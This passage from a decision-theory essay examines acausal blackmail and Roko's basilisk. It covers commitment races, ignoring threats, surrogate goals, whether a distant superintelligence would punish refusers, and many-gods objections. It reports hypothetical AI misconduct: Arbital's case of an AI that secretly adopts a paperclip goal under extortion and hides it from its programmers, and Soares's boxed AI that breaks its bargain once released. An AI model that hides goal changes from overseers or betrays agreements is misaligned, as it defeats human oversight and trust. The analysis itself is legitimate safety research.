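The idea that whoever binds themselves first wins comes from ordinary bargaining. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analyses how a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Two parachutists land far apart and need to meet, and one has a radio that can transmit but not receive. That parachutist can announce a position and sit down, and the other cannot argue and has to do all the walking. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

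Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that commitment races, in which each side gains by binding itself first, are a danger for consequentialists. By this he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. But an agent that commits early knows little when it does so, and two agents may make incompatible commitments, like drivers in a game of Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

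In this argument, an agent comes second if it has already worked out the other's commitment when it settles its own. The order has little to do with clock time, because Kokotajlo's agents learn about each other by reasoning, each at its own pace. Suppose the mayor could bind themselves on Monday and the boss can't act until Tuesday. If the mayor predicts on Monday that the boss will threaten regardless, a vow to refuse looks like a certain loss of 50, so the mayor doesn't make it. The boss then comes first, even though he acts a day later. If the boss instead predicts that the mayor will refuse regardless, he has no reason to visit the hypnotist, even if the mayor never makes a vow.

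A blackmailer that doesn't exist yet could come first in this sense, but so could its victim, by deciding to refuse without working out what the blackmailer has committed to. People who fear they have missed a deadline are confusing this sense of "first" with being earlier in time. Someone who learned about acausal blackmail years ago hasn't lost the chance to come first just because they never vowed to refuse. They would lose it by working out a particular blackmailer's commitment and then adapting to it.

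*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the worse one's commitments and has to respond to them. In the number game from Soares and Fallenstein, a human wrote 9, and the agent that foresaw this was left to write 1. If the argument is right, a superintelligence's commitment has little influence on a person, because the person can't check what it has committed to. The better predictor could respond by choosing not to predict the other side, as a driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. But a blackmailer that doesn't predict its victim can't know whether a threat would work.

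*The Commitment Races problem* cautions that vowing to follow a policy forever, before understanding what it implies, can also do harm. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, the central idea of UDT, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

Even sensible agents could clash. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the strategy that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses from the one that turns out best. Suppose the boss thinks there is an even chance that the mayor will refuse whatever happens. Committing to the threat earns him 9.5 on average (half of 20, less half of 1), so he does it. Half the time he then has to follow through, and both sides would have done better without the threat, even though neither made a mistake in reasoning.

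Soares has also argued that a good decision theory does not guarantee good outcomes. In his view, agents following something like FDT cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, so a powerful AI of this kind would not leave humanity a share of the universe out of a general spirit of cooperation. An FDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the million is put in the opaque box regardless of what the agent will do, and it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. It also has no better options than anyone else against a blackmailing boss who was going to make the threat anyway.

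### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get caught in commitment races. Dai, who first proposed UDT, has worked on the problem since 2009 and is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept trades and ignore threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question on LessWrong, quotes his argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it can always behave like one. Nobody threatens a rock, because it can't respond. Being able to respond helps an agent when it is offered a trade that benefits both sides, but not when it is threatened.

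In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can also press a button marked Nuke, which lowers both players' payoffs by 100. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A bully can announce that it will defect, and that it will press Nuke unless the other player cooperates. A player who responds to threats then cooperates and gets 0. A player that always defects and can't respond to threats (a "rock") gives the bully no reason to make the threat, and gets 1.

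CronoDAS, the user asking, objects that a bully might have a good reason to nuke rocks. If it spared them, its other victims would turn themselves into rocks. Nuking an occasional rock keeps everyone else convinced that they should surrender. Yudkowsky's argument makes an exception for agents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding, and this bully is close to that exception. But it accepts losses in some cases in order to gain in the rest, as the crime boss does, rather than out of spite.

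Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online guide, acknowledges a related gap in the family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. It describes an agent of this family that sees a CDT opponent will give in, and uses the Nuke button to extort cooperation from it. A cleverer agent can then do the same to the first one, by arranging to press Nuke if the first agent picks any policy except unconditional cooperation. Surrender scores best under the guide's formula for comparing policies, so the first agent surrenders. The guide's view is that a correct theory would refuse, but that deriving an equilibrium without blackmail is still an open problem. The case for refusing unconditionally therefore rests partly on a theorem that its defenders expect but have not proved.

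CronoDAS later endorsed a compromise in which the victim sometimes gives in, but refuses often enough that bullying earns less than cooperating. With the payoffs above, a bully whose victim gives in with probability p gets 3p − 100(1 − p) on average. If p is below 102/103, or about 99%, this is less than the 2 the bully would get from mutual cooperation. If the victim gives in 99 times in 100, the bully gets 1.97 on average and the victim loses 1. A victim who always refuses loses 100 against a bully who can't back down.

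The victim loses little by compromising here because nuking hurts the bully so badly. In the basic blackmail game, the blackmailer loses only 1 by following through, so the victim must give in less than one time in 21 to make threats unprofitable. A victim who gives in 4% of the time to a blackmailer committed to threatening regardless loses 48.8 on average, barely less than the 50 lost by always refusing. How well a victim can cope with a committed blackmailer therefore depends mainly on how much the blackmailer loses by following through.

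A victim may be able to raise the blackmailer's cost of following through by committing to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which someone can destroy another person's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000. The threat is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of payment is above one in three. If the victim is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of her money, at a cost of $1,000 to himself, following through costs her $2,500, and she needs a chance of payment above 71%. Nobody can retaliate like this against a blackmailer in another universe, and even where retaliation is possible, a promise to retaliate can look like another threat.

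### Telling a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky's rule needs a way to tell threats from offers, and the payoffs alone don't provide one. Someone who offers to sell food and someone who offers not to blow up a car both propose that the other person pay to avoid something worse. They differ in the baseline, which is what would have happened if the proposer had made no demand. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, argues that the rule against responding to blackmail relies mostly on an intuition about this baseline. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be what people call a situation once their minds have told them not to cooperate.

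The discussion under the post includes two awkward cases. In one, a bystander will save a drowning child only for $1,000. In the other, firefighters strike for better pay, and the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering people. The table shows how three proposed baselines classify the demand and the strike.

| Baseline | Bystander wants $1,000 | Firefighters strike |
|---|---|---|
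| The other side does nothing | offer | offer |
| The other side does what it ought to do | threat | threat if they owe the city their work at the current pay, otherwise an offer |
| The other side acts as if nobody could respond to its incentives | threat from someone who would have helped for free, offer from someone who would have walked on | threat if they would have kept working, offer if they would have left |

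The first baseline is simple, but it treats letting a child drown as neutral, and most people would call the bystander's demand extortion. The second fits that reaction, but it makes the disagreement an ethical one, and the two sides in a strike, for example, already disagree about what each owes the other.

The third is the closest to Yudkowsky's argument about rocks, since a rock can't respond to incentives. It gives a victim useful advice, because refusing to pay makes sense if the bystander would then rescue the child anyway, but not if they would walk on. However, people can manipulate it, since a bystander could make themselves indifferent to drowning children so that their threats count as offers. One fix is to ask whether they would have become indifferent if nobody ever paid, but this requires knowing their history as well as their present desires, just as the mayor needed to know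 why the boss had visited the hypnotist.

Another commenter suggests asking whether one would want to attract more people like the one making the demand. A buyer wants to attract traders, but a victim doesn't want to attract blackmailers. The drowning child is a mixed case, because paying rescuers might lead people to patrol ponds, which parents would welcome, or it might lead people who would have helped for free to hold out for money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* applies a similar test to whole practices, asking whether a practice makes the average person better off. It points out that a law punishing bystanders who fail to help is technically extortion if a selfish person would by default walk past, yet most people have reason to support it.

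Roko's basilisk is easier to classify than the strike. An AI that spent resources punishing people who hadn't helped create it would have no reason to do so if nobody could respond to the prospect of punishment. That makes the punishment a threat by the first and third baselines. Only the second leaves room for doubt, since someone who believes everyone has a duty to fund AI research could regard the punishment as enforcing it. The hard cases therefore give a frightened person little reason to doubt that a policy of ignoring threats would cover the basilisk.

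Differences over what counts as a threat matter more between powerful agents who have both sworn to resist threats. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each commit early on to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two solutions can recommend different divisions. When the AIs meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as extortion, and their commitments force them into a war.

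Arbital describes a method Yudkowsky suggested for reducing the losses from such disagreements, using the example of dividing $10. Someone who thinks $5 each is fair should accept any offer of at least $5, and should accept lower offers with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. Under Arbital's formula, the responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and the responder about $3.30. Two people with slightly different ideas of fairness therefore usually reach a deal. But the other side can use the same method to punish people in proportion to how far their idea of fairness departs from its own, and Yudkowsky's suggestion doesn't determine whose idea should prevail.

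### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make it harmless for a blackmailer to carry out a threat, since threats may sometimes fail. Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing future suffering, has described one such method, giving an agent a surrogate goal. The agent comes to care about something unimportant exactly as much as it cares about whatever a blackmailer would otherwise threaten.

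In the basic blackmail game, suppose the victim makes itself care as much about a particular glass marble as about the secret. The blackmailer can now threaten to smash the marble instead. If the victim pays nine times in ten, as before, the blackmailer still earns 17.9 on average, assuming that smashing the marble also reduces its payoff by 1. By the victim's original values, the average loss falls from 23 to 18, because a refusal now leads to a broken marble rather than a revealed secret.

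The marble works as a surrogate only if the blackmailer knows about it and believes that the victim really cares about it. If the victim gives in less readily over the marble than over the secret, the blackmailer will go back to threatening to publish the secret. If smashing the marble costs the blackmailer less than publishing did, the surrogate will attract new threats. At a cost of 0.1 instead of 1, a threat becomes worthwhile once the chance of payment is above 0.5%, down from about 5%.

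Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced for people who send representatives to bargain for them. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the original bargaining would have gone. For instance, two governments might agree to run a war game wherever their armies would have fought, and to accept its result. Neither has to know who would have won, whose demands were fair or who committed first, so the method avoids the questions that make commitment races hard to resolve. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on the method in April 2026.

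Both sides have to accept such an arrangement, but a blackmailer has no reason to object to one that leaves its own payoffs unchanged. A more basic difficulty for human victims is that people can't make themselves care about a marble as much as about their own safety, and they couldn't show a distant blackmailer that they did. Designers of artificial agents might be able to make an agent care in this way and show a blackmailer that it does.

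## Whether a distant blackmailer would carry out its threat

A surrogate goal is only worth having if blackmailers sometimes carry out their threats. A blackmailer that interacts with its victims may have a reason to do so, because backing down once would make its next victim harder to frighten. A distant blackmailer usually lacks this reason, because the people it wanted to influence have already made their choices, or they live in another universe and will never learn what it did.

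### Punishing after the choice is made

Suppose an AI comes into existence and finds records of who helped to create it and who refused. Under the payoffs of the basic blackmail game, punishing a refuser lowers the AI's payoff by 1. Punishment can't change who helped, so an AI that follows CDT leaves the refuser alone, even if it would have liked people to expect punishment. An AI that follows EDT does the same once it has read the records, because punishing someone would give it no new evidence about a choice it already knows.

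An AI that doesn't exist yet can't bind itself to punish anyone. Once it exists, it might modify itself to reliably punish people who study it from then on. But as Soares and Fallenstein found in the retro blackmail problem, causal decision theory gives it no reason to extend that punishment to anyone who refused earlier.

Someone on LessWrong made this objection to Horosphere, who answered that an AI might have learned a theory like UDT before becoming superintelligent, or might notice that acausal blackmail would let it exist in more possible worlds. The critic replied that learning about a theory is different from adopting it, and that a CDT agent doesn't count possible worlds that way. Soares and Fallenstein's result supports the critic, because it means that a CDT agent's own incentives would not turn it into a UDT agent. Competition would not necessarily favour UDT agents either. *Responses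 to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a theory can maximise expected utility by its own standard without helping its followers acquire more resources. But people might still build an AI that follows UDT or FDT, so the lack of a causal motive does not rule out punishment.

An FDT or UDT blackmailer might punish people who refused to help, because people who foresaw that it wouldn't punish them would have been less likely to help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent as acting as though it could control events in its past. If the benefit of the extra help outweighs the downside of punishing, such a blackmailer punishes, even though punishing achieves nothing by then.

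A distant blackmailer would carry out its threat only if doing so got it more of what it wants, not out of spite or principle. This extends a point Soares makes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), which argues that agents of this family cooperate only on the same condition.

### Yudkowsky's argument about bluffing

Yudkowsky set out the main argument that a blackmailer wouldn't carry out its threat in a 2014 Reddit comment, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces. He begins with the point that the blackmailer has no causal motive to do so, since carrying out the threat can't affect whether the victim gave in, but he doesn't rely on it. Many people, including him, have challenged the claim that rational agents must defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and he grants that most of these challenges would also weaken the causal objection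 to the basilisk.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the victim would need to know the blackmailer well enough to tell a bluff from a real threat. Otherwise the blackmailer has no reason to do more than bluff, because its best outcome is that the victim believes the threat and complies while it uses no resources on punishment. Similarly, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best by being trusted and then defecting. Yudkowsky thinks two AIs with very good knowledge of each other, both strongly motivated to cooperate, might overcome that problem. But he wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried.

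He also asks why anyone would try to model the blackmailer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies players who can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other, and compares this to giving up payoff so that the other player can commit. That can be worthwhile when trust would help both sides. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she can't simulate the robot, Bob does best by having it cheat her, so she walks away and both get nothing. But a blackmail victim who worked hard to model the blackmailer would be helping it make a commitment that harms the victim.

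Yudkowsky said he knew of other obstacles but kept them to himself in case someone found a way around the ones he had given. Readers can't evaluate those unpublished arguments, so they can judge his case only by his argument about bluffing.

### When follow-through pays

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of the victim's compliance to the blackmailer, and c the cost of punishing one refusal. Suppose the victim complies with probability p if the blackmailer really would punish refusers, and with probability b if it is bluffing. Really punishing then brings the blackmailer pV − (1 − p)c on average, while bluffing brings bV. Follow-through pays only if

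(1 − p)c < V × (p − b)

The left side is the blackmailer's expected loss from punishing. The right side is the value of compliance times how much the punishment being real changes the chance of compliance. If the victim can't tell whether the punishment is real, p equals b, the right side is zero, and punishing isn't worthwhile, however small the expected loss.

The table shows the blackmailer's average payoff when V is 20, c is 1, and the victim complies half the time with a threat that seems real.

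| | Victim can spot a bluff | Victim cannot spot a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer would punish | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| Blackmailer is bluffing | 0 | +10 |

The blackmailer gains 9.5 by being willing to punish if the victim can spot a bluff, but loses 0.5 from carrying out the punishments if the victim can't. In this example, following through is worthwhile only if making the threat real raises the chance of compliance by more than 2.5 percentage points.

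Fear raises p and b together, so someone who is terrified of the blackmailer gives it no more reason to punish them than someone who has never heard of it, as long as neither can spot a bluff. The same is true of someone who has not committed to refusing. They may be quite likely to comply, which makes them a good target for a bluff, but if they fall for one, they lose only what they give up by complying. Failing to precommit would expose them to punishment only if it widened the gap between p and b.

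The inequality applies only to blackmailers who punish for gain. A being that enjoyed punishing people could do so without gaining anything else, but the victim's policy would not have given it a reason to punish. People might also build an AI that punishes refusers whether or not it gains anything by doing so. Someone replying to Horosphere pointed out that people would first have to agree to build a menacing AI rather than another kind, which is a strange thing to agree on.

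### How small a difference would be enough

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why the AI couldn't reason that punishing people makes them slightly more likely to cooperate. If that made the AI more likely to exist, punishing them might be worth the resources. This is a good question because even a very small increase in probability can be enough.

Even a weak link between a choice and a prediction of it can affect which choice is better. Soares notes that in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, taking one box is better if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which means the choice changes the chance of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points. Similarly, if a superintelligence's expected loss from punishing someone were a millionth of the value of their compliance, carrying out the threat would be worthwhile if doing so raised the chance of compliance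 by more than one in a million.

The resources needed for punishment are therefore, by themselves, only a weak reason to expect an AI not to carry out its threat. An AI with enormous resources might need only a tiny share of them. Horosphere accepts a similar test, in which the AI compares the share of its resources that punishment would use with the increase in the share of possible worlds where it exists. But Horosphere disputes that the increase would be zero.

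In the commenter's example, the punishment itself, not just the idea of it, has to raise the probability of cooperation. Someone who learned about the basilisk from a forum post would ordinarily have read the same post and worried just as much whatever the AI eventually did, so the gap between p and b would be zero. The gap could be larger only if the person's conclusion about the AI somehow depended on what the AI really would do.

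### Whether a simple model is enough

Horosphere thinks it does depend on this. Most of a superintelligence's mind would have no bearing on whether it punishes people, because the argument for punishing them is short enough for a human to follow. A superintelligence considering the same argument would reach the same conclusion, so the person and the AI would be like the calculators in Paris and Tokyo.

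One objection is that the AI might work through the human's reasoning in an isolated part of its mind and then ignore the result. Horosphere replies that under a theory like FDT, the same reasoning determines both what the human concludes and what the AI does, so if the AI can reasonably ignore the result, the human must have been mistaken in thinking the argument sound. This is true, but it doesn't help Horosphere much, because a mistaken person can find the argument just as convincing as someone who is right. A person who can't tell which they are can't tell whether the AI is bluffing.

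Soares describes a similar difficulty with promises. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, someone has locked up an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and considers releasing it in return for half the universe. They look at its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. On average, they would get a quarter of the universe, which seems better than their alternatives, so they release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI, because they couldn't have told the difference. A treacherous AI gets twice as many paperclips, so the AI has no reason to keep the bargain.

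Understanding most of the AI would not solve this. Soares imagines that the AI could include a few parts that an alien superintelligence can understand but a human can't. It could then keep its bargains with the alien and break those with the human. A blackmailer could likewise reserve its real threats for minds that can check them. Someone who complies because they guess there is a 50% chance of punishment treats the threat as the person in Soares's story treats the promise, and gives the blackmailer just as little reason to follow through.

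Horosphere also notes that Yudkowsky has suggested it would be rational to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a paperclip-making AI from another universe. If so, cooperation can't require detailed knowledge of the other mind. But Yudkowsky's theory recommends cooperating only if each player knows certain things about the other, in particular that both follow the theory. A thought experiment can stipulate that they know this, but a person worrying about the basilisk has no way to find out.

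*Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that a person would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to simulate such an AI. This puts too much weight on size, because a human can completely understand a ten-line program, and two such programs can make reliable deals. But a program that short can't punish anybody, and a person who knew that a superintelligence contained those ten lines would still have to know that nothing else in it would override them.

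Horosphere's reply still somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which is strongest if the gap between p and b is exactly zero. Nobody has proved that it is. Human guesses about how a superintelligence would reason may be very slightly better than chance, because good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions. Even a tiny gap could then be enough to justify punishment if punishing took few resources. Calculating the gap would require a theory of logical dependence, which FDT still lacks.

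The gap could also be negative, because people who correctly concluded that an AI would punish them might try harder to stop anyone from building it, as a commenter warned Roko. Being a real punisher would then make the AI less likely to exist, and it would do better to bluff or make no threat, even if punishing people took very few resources. Horosphere has shown that a human might know something relevant about the blackmailer, but not that this knowledge would make punishing people worthwhile.

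### Punishing in only a few worlds

Horosphere suggests that an AI could save resources by punishing people only in universes with some improbable, randomly distributed property. This would reduce the left side of the inequality but wouldn't help with the right side. A victim who can't tell an AI that always punishes from one that never does will find it even harder to recognise an AI that punishes one time in a thousand.

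If the victim does know the policy, the blackmailer in the basic game can save at most 60% of its costs without losing its influence. If it punished only 40% of refusals, a victim who refused would lose 20 on average (40% of 50), the same as by paying. If it punished fewer, the victim would refuse. Saving 60% lowers the required gap in the earlier example from 2.5 percentage points to 1.

The blackmailer could punish less often if it made each punishment worse. If it punished one refusal in a thousand, the victim would have to lose 20,000 from each punishment instead of 50. If the blackmailer's own loss from each punishment were also 400 times as large, it would still lose 0.4 per refusal on average. It would lose less only if its loss grew more slowly than the victim's, which is possible but is an extra assumption.

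Random punishment also works only if the victim can't predict the outcome of the randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* distinguishes players who can predict the other side's source of randomness from players who can't. A victim who could predict it would know whether their own world was one of those selected, and could safely refuse if it wasn't.

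Even if all these difficulties were solved, the proposal would make punishment rarer. If a blackmailer that certainly existed punished one refusal in a thousand, someone who refused would have a 0.1% chance of being punished. The proposal might make a threat feasible, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that failing to precommit is likely to lead to suffering.

### Short proofs instead of simulations

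The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that two civilisations could avoid an endless loop of mutual simulation by writing short arguments or proofs about each other, much as FairBot does. This would also save a great deal of computation. If he is right, the loop does not rule out acausal blackmail, although some people think it does.

Critch's example is Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be some statement, such as "we both cooperate", and let □x mean that x is provable. If □(□x → x) → x holds, then x follows in six lines:

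1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any statement.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the starting condition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The condition in line 3 means that the two agents will cooperate if they can prove that a proof of their cooperation would lead them to cooperate. Agents who know this about each other can reach an agreement without simulating anything.

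This is a good answer to anyone who thinks acausal blackmail fails only because simulations take too much computation. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a victim who doesn't know how the blackmailer makes decisions can't write line 3. Line 3 also describes the victim's own behaviour. If x is "the victim complies and the blackmailer punishes refusers", the victim can make x false by being an agent that doesn't comply when it sees such a proof.

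Readers of Critch's post disagree about how far proofs can replace simulations. One expects civilisations to run some simulations too, because each method will eventually have diminishing returns. Another points out that searching for proofs can take an impractical amount of computation, and that nobody knows a natural way to extend these results far beyond simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch, who has proved theorems about whether acausal trade is feasible, believes that no powerful dangerous ideas about it survive clear reasoning, and says so to reassure people who are worried.

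### A blackmailer with a simpler mind

Whether the alien would carry out its threat depends on how well the victim can check what the alien would do, and the victim has never observed the alien. Giving the alien an obedient superintelligence is meant to avoid Yudkowsky's objection, but it mainly helps the alien understand the victim.

A simpler mind is easier to model only if the victim knows which mind it is. As someone replied to the poster, there are immensely many possible aliens and no evidence for choosing among them. Humans have limited minds too, and people often can't tell whether a stranger would carry out a threat, even face to face. The alien would also prefer to be believed without punishing anyone. The appeal to a simpler mind is the weakest of the replies, since it makes the victim's calculation easier without supplying the facts it needs.

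### Wei Dai's caveat

Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Dai is "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because the argument would no longer apply.

Two advanced AIs might be able to read each other's code or prove things about each other's decisions. Suppose one of them would comply with a real threat nine times in ten and never with a bluff. Under the inequality and payoffs used earlier, a policy of carrying out threats would lose the blackmailer 0.1 on average and gain it 18. But the knowledge that lets the victim recognise a real threat could also let the blackmailer recognise a firm refusal, so the victim would not necessarily lose. The outcome would depend on the commitment problems that arise when each side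 can predict the other.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives the example of an AI that thinks about what a distant paperclip-making superintelligence would do. The AI concludes that the superintelligence will do something very bad unless the AI adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. The article suggests designing the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about alien civilisations at all. It adds that the scenario is not dangerous for an agent that can't model such a mind or doesn't consider the relevant decision theories.

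A commenter on the Arbital page finds the concern unconvincing. They argue that an AI with that much computing power would probably be thinking about how to think anyway, so its designers would already need to make sure it could judge its own weaknesses. The reply is that the danger is an AI whose goals keep it from using most of its abilities, but that models something hostile without such limits. Neither of them has a worked example of an AI being blackmailed this way, and they disagree mostly about which problems designers should tackle first.

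Dai thinks that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from superintelligence. Dai therefore wants civilisation to protect and improve its ability to do philosophy, and wants future AIs to be good enough at philosophy to correct their users' mistakes. These are tasks for researchers and AI designers. A private vow today to refuse blackmail would have little influence on what one advanced AI could later extort from another.

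## Whether rival blackmailers and shared norms remove the danger

Anyone who can imagine an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it can just as easily imagine a rival AI that punishes people who did help. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* discusses a suggestion by the LessWrong user Interstice that there may be too many such rivals for anyone to make an informed decision to obey one. The idea comes from an old debate about Pascal's wager.

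### The many-gods objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents the wager as an expected utility calculation. Believing brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists and f the utility of believing if God does not. The expected utility of believing is then ∞ × p + f × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Not believing has finite expected utility, so believing has the higher expected utility however small p is.

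The many-gods objection is that the same reasoning supports belief in other gods. Diderot wrote in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." The philosopher James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to add more gods. For every real number x, there might be a god who would rather contemplate x than do anything else.

Inventing rival gods is not enough to defeat Pascal's Wager, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that the other gods must also offer infinite rewards, and that their requirements must conflict. If every god would accept belief in any god, the wager still works. Even if their requirements conflict, a person might do better to pick one god at random than to pick none. Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, removes that advantage.

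Likewise, a second blackmailer offsets the first only if its punishment is comparably bad and no single act would satisfy both. *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a counterpart to the perverse master, an AI that punishes people for having obeyed Roko's basilisk.

### Comparing the two risks

Let a be the chance that refusing a demand leads to punishment, and b the chance that complying with it does. Suppose both punishments mean a loss of L, and complying means a further loss of k. The expected loss is aL from refusing and bL + k from complying, so complying is better only if

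a − b > k/L

If k is 500 and L is 1,000,000, as in earlier examples, a must exceed b by more than 0.05 percentage points for complying to be better. If a is 0.1% and b is 0.04%, refusing loses 1,000 on average and complying loses 900. If b is 0.06% instead, complying loses 1,100 and refusing is better. As the punishment gets worse, k/L gets closer to zero, so for an extremely bad punishment the test is whether a is greater than b.

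Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, derives the same condition for religious belief. Believing is the better bet only if a god who saves believers is more probable than a god who saves sceptics. Duncan argues that the mere possibility of a sceptics' god does not defeat the wager. Some critics think it does, because any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility. In Duncan's counterexample, an urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if the drawn marble is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet the first is obviously better.

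Probabilities therefore still matter when the stakes are enormous. Someone who dismisses Roko's basilisk by describing an AI with the opposite demand has shown only that b is above zero. To show that complying is pointless, they also need a reason to think b is about as large as a.

### Pascal's mugging

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) retells and extends Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, which raises the same problem with finite rewards. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal refuses. When he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. The mugger eventually claims magical powers that would let him deliver any reward he promises.

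In Hiller and Hasan's version, Pascal tries to protect himself by giving larger promises lower probabilities. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that for any promise of x days, 2ˣ other muggers are silently promising the same. The expected value of handing over the wallet now has no upper limit. Pascal can choose probabilities that fall even faster, but his only reason to do so is to keep his wallet.

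Hiller and Hasan propose that Pascal can disregard a mugger's offer of a tiny chance at a huge reward if there are many similar rewards, which nobody has mentioned, that he might receive by refusing. The mugger's offer seems special because he is there making it. Roko's basilisk similarly stands out because Roko described it and people kept repeating the description, which is no evidence that such an AI is more likely than its unmentioned rivals. But the proposal works only if the unmentioned possibilities are symmetric with the mentioned one, which Horosphere denies.

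### Whether some demands are likelier than others

Defenders of Pascal's wager have long argued that some gods are more probable than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them, while William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect god is the simplest hypothesis. Others restrict the wager to the religions Pascal's readers took seriously, but Paul Saka replies that those readers knew of many religions and could easily have imagined more.

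There is more reason to single out the basilisk than most of Cargile's gods. Horosphere argues that we can expect a future AI to want to exist, but have no comparable reason to expect one that wants not to. In *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a commenter adds that future AIs won't be a random sample of all possible minds, because people build AIs to do useful work, which most possible minds could not do. Anyone arguing from rival AIs therefore has to consider the ones people might build. This is correct, so we can't simply assume that a and b are equal.

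However, the wish to exist increases both chances. An AI of this kind wants itself to exist, not just some AI. Someone who speeds up AI research makes some AIs more likely and others less likely, including those that slower research would have produced. If the first group has a motive to punish people for delay, the second has the same motive to punish them for haste. Showing that a is greater than b would require knowing which group is larger and which is more willing to punish.

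Horosphere replies that the rivals might cooperate. Theories such as FDT are supposed to help agents coordinate, so it would be strange if superintelligences that used them could not agree on a common demand. They might well agree on one, but they could also agree to make no demands, which would spare them the effort of punishing people. If they did agree on a demand, a human would have to work out the terms of a bargain between minds far more complicated than the human's own.

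Some rivals might also protect people directly. Horosphere considers a friendly superintelligence that attacks others for mistreating the kind of beings that created them. If a hostile AI expected to lose a millionth of its territory this way, punishing people would have to increase the proportion of possible worlds in which it exists by at least a millionth to be worthwhile. Horosphere thinks it could, and adds that hostile AIs might outnumber friendly ones or be too far away to meet them. Nobody has estimated any of these quantities.

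Duncan reaches a similar impasse over the gods. Scripture is some evidence for a god who saves only Christians, but Duncan thinks it would be less unjust to reward people for respecting a lack of evidence than for believing without evidence, which slightly favours a god who saves sceptics. Duncan puts the probability of each god far below 1% and doubts that anyone can detect a difference of, say, 0.001% between them. People are no better placed to compare a and b. If L is large enough, even a faint suspicion that a is greater would favour complying, but the next plausible argument could reverse that suspicion, so it is a poor basis for a decision that requires sacrifice.

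### Threats with no identifiable demand

The danger remains even if a and b are equal. If both are 1%, complying is pointless, but the person still has a 1% chance of being punished whatever they do. The person who proposed the alien scenario made this objection to critics.

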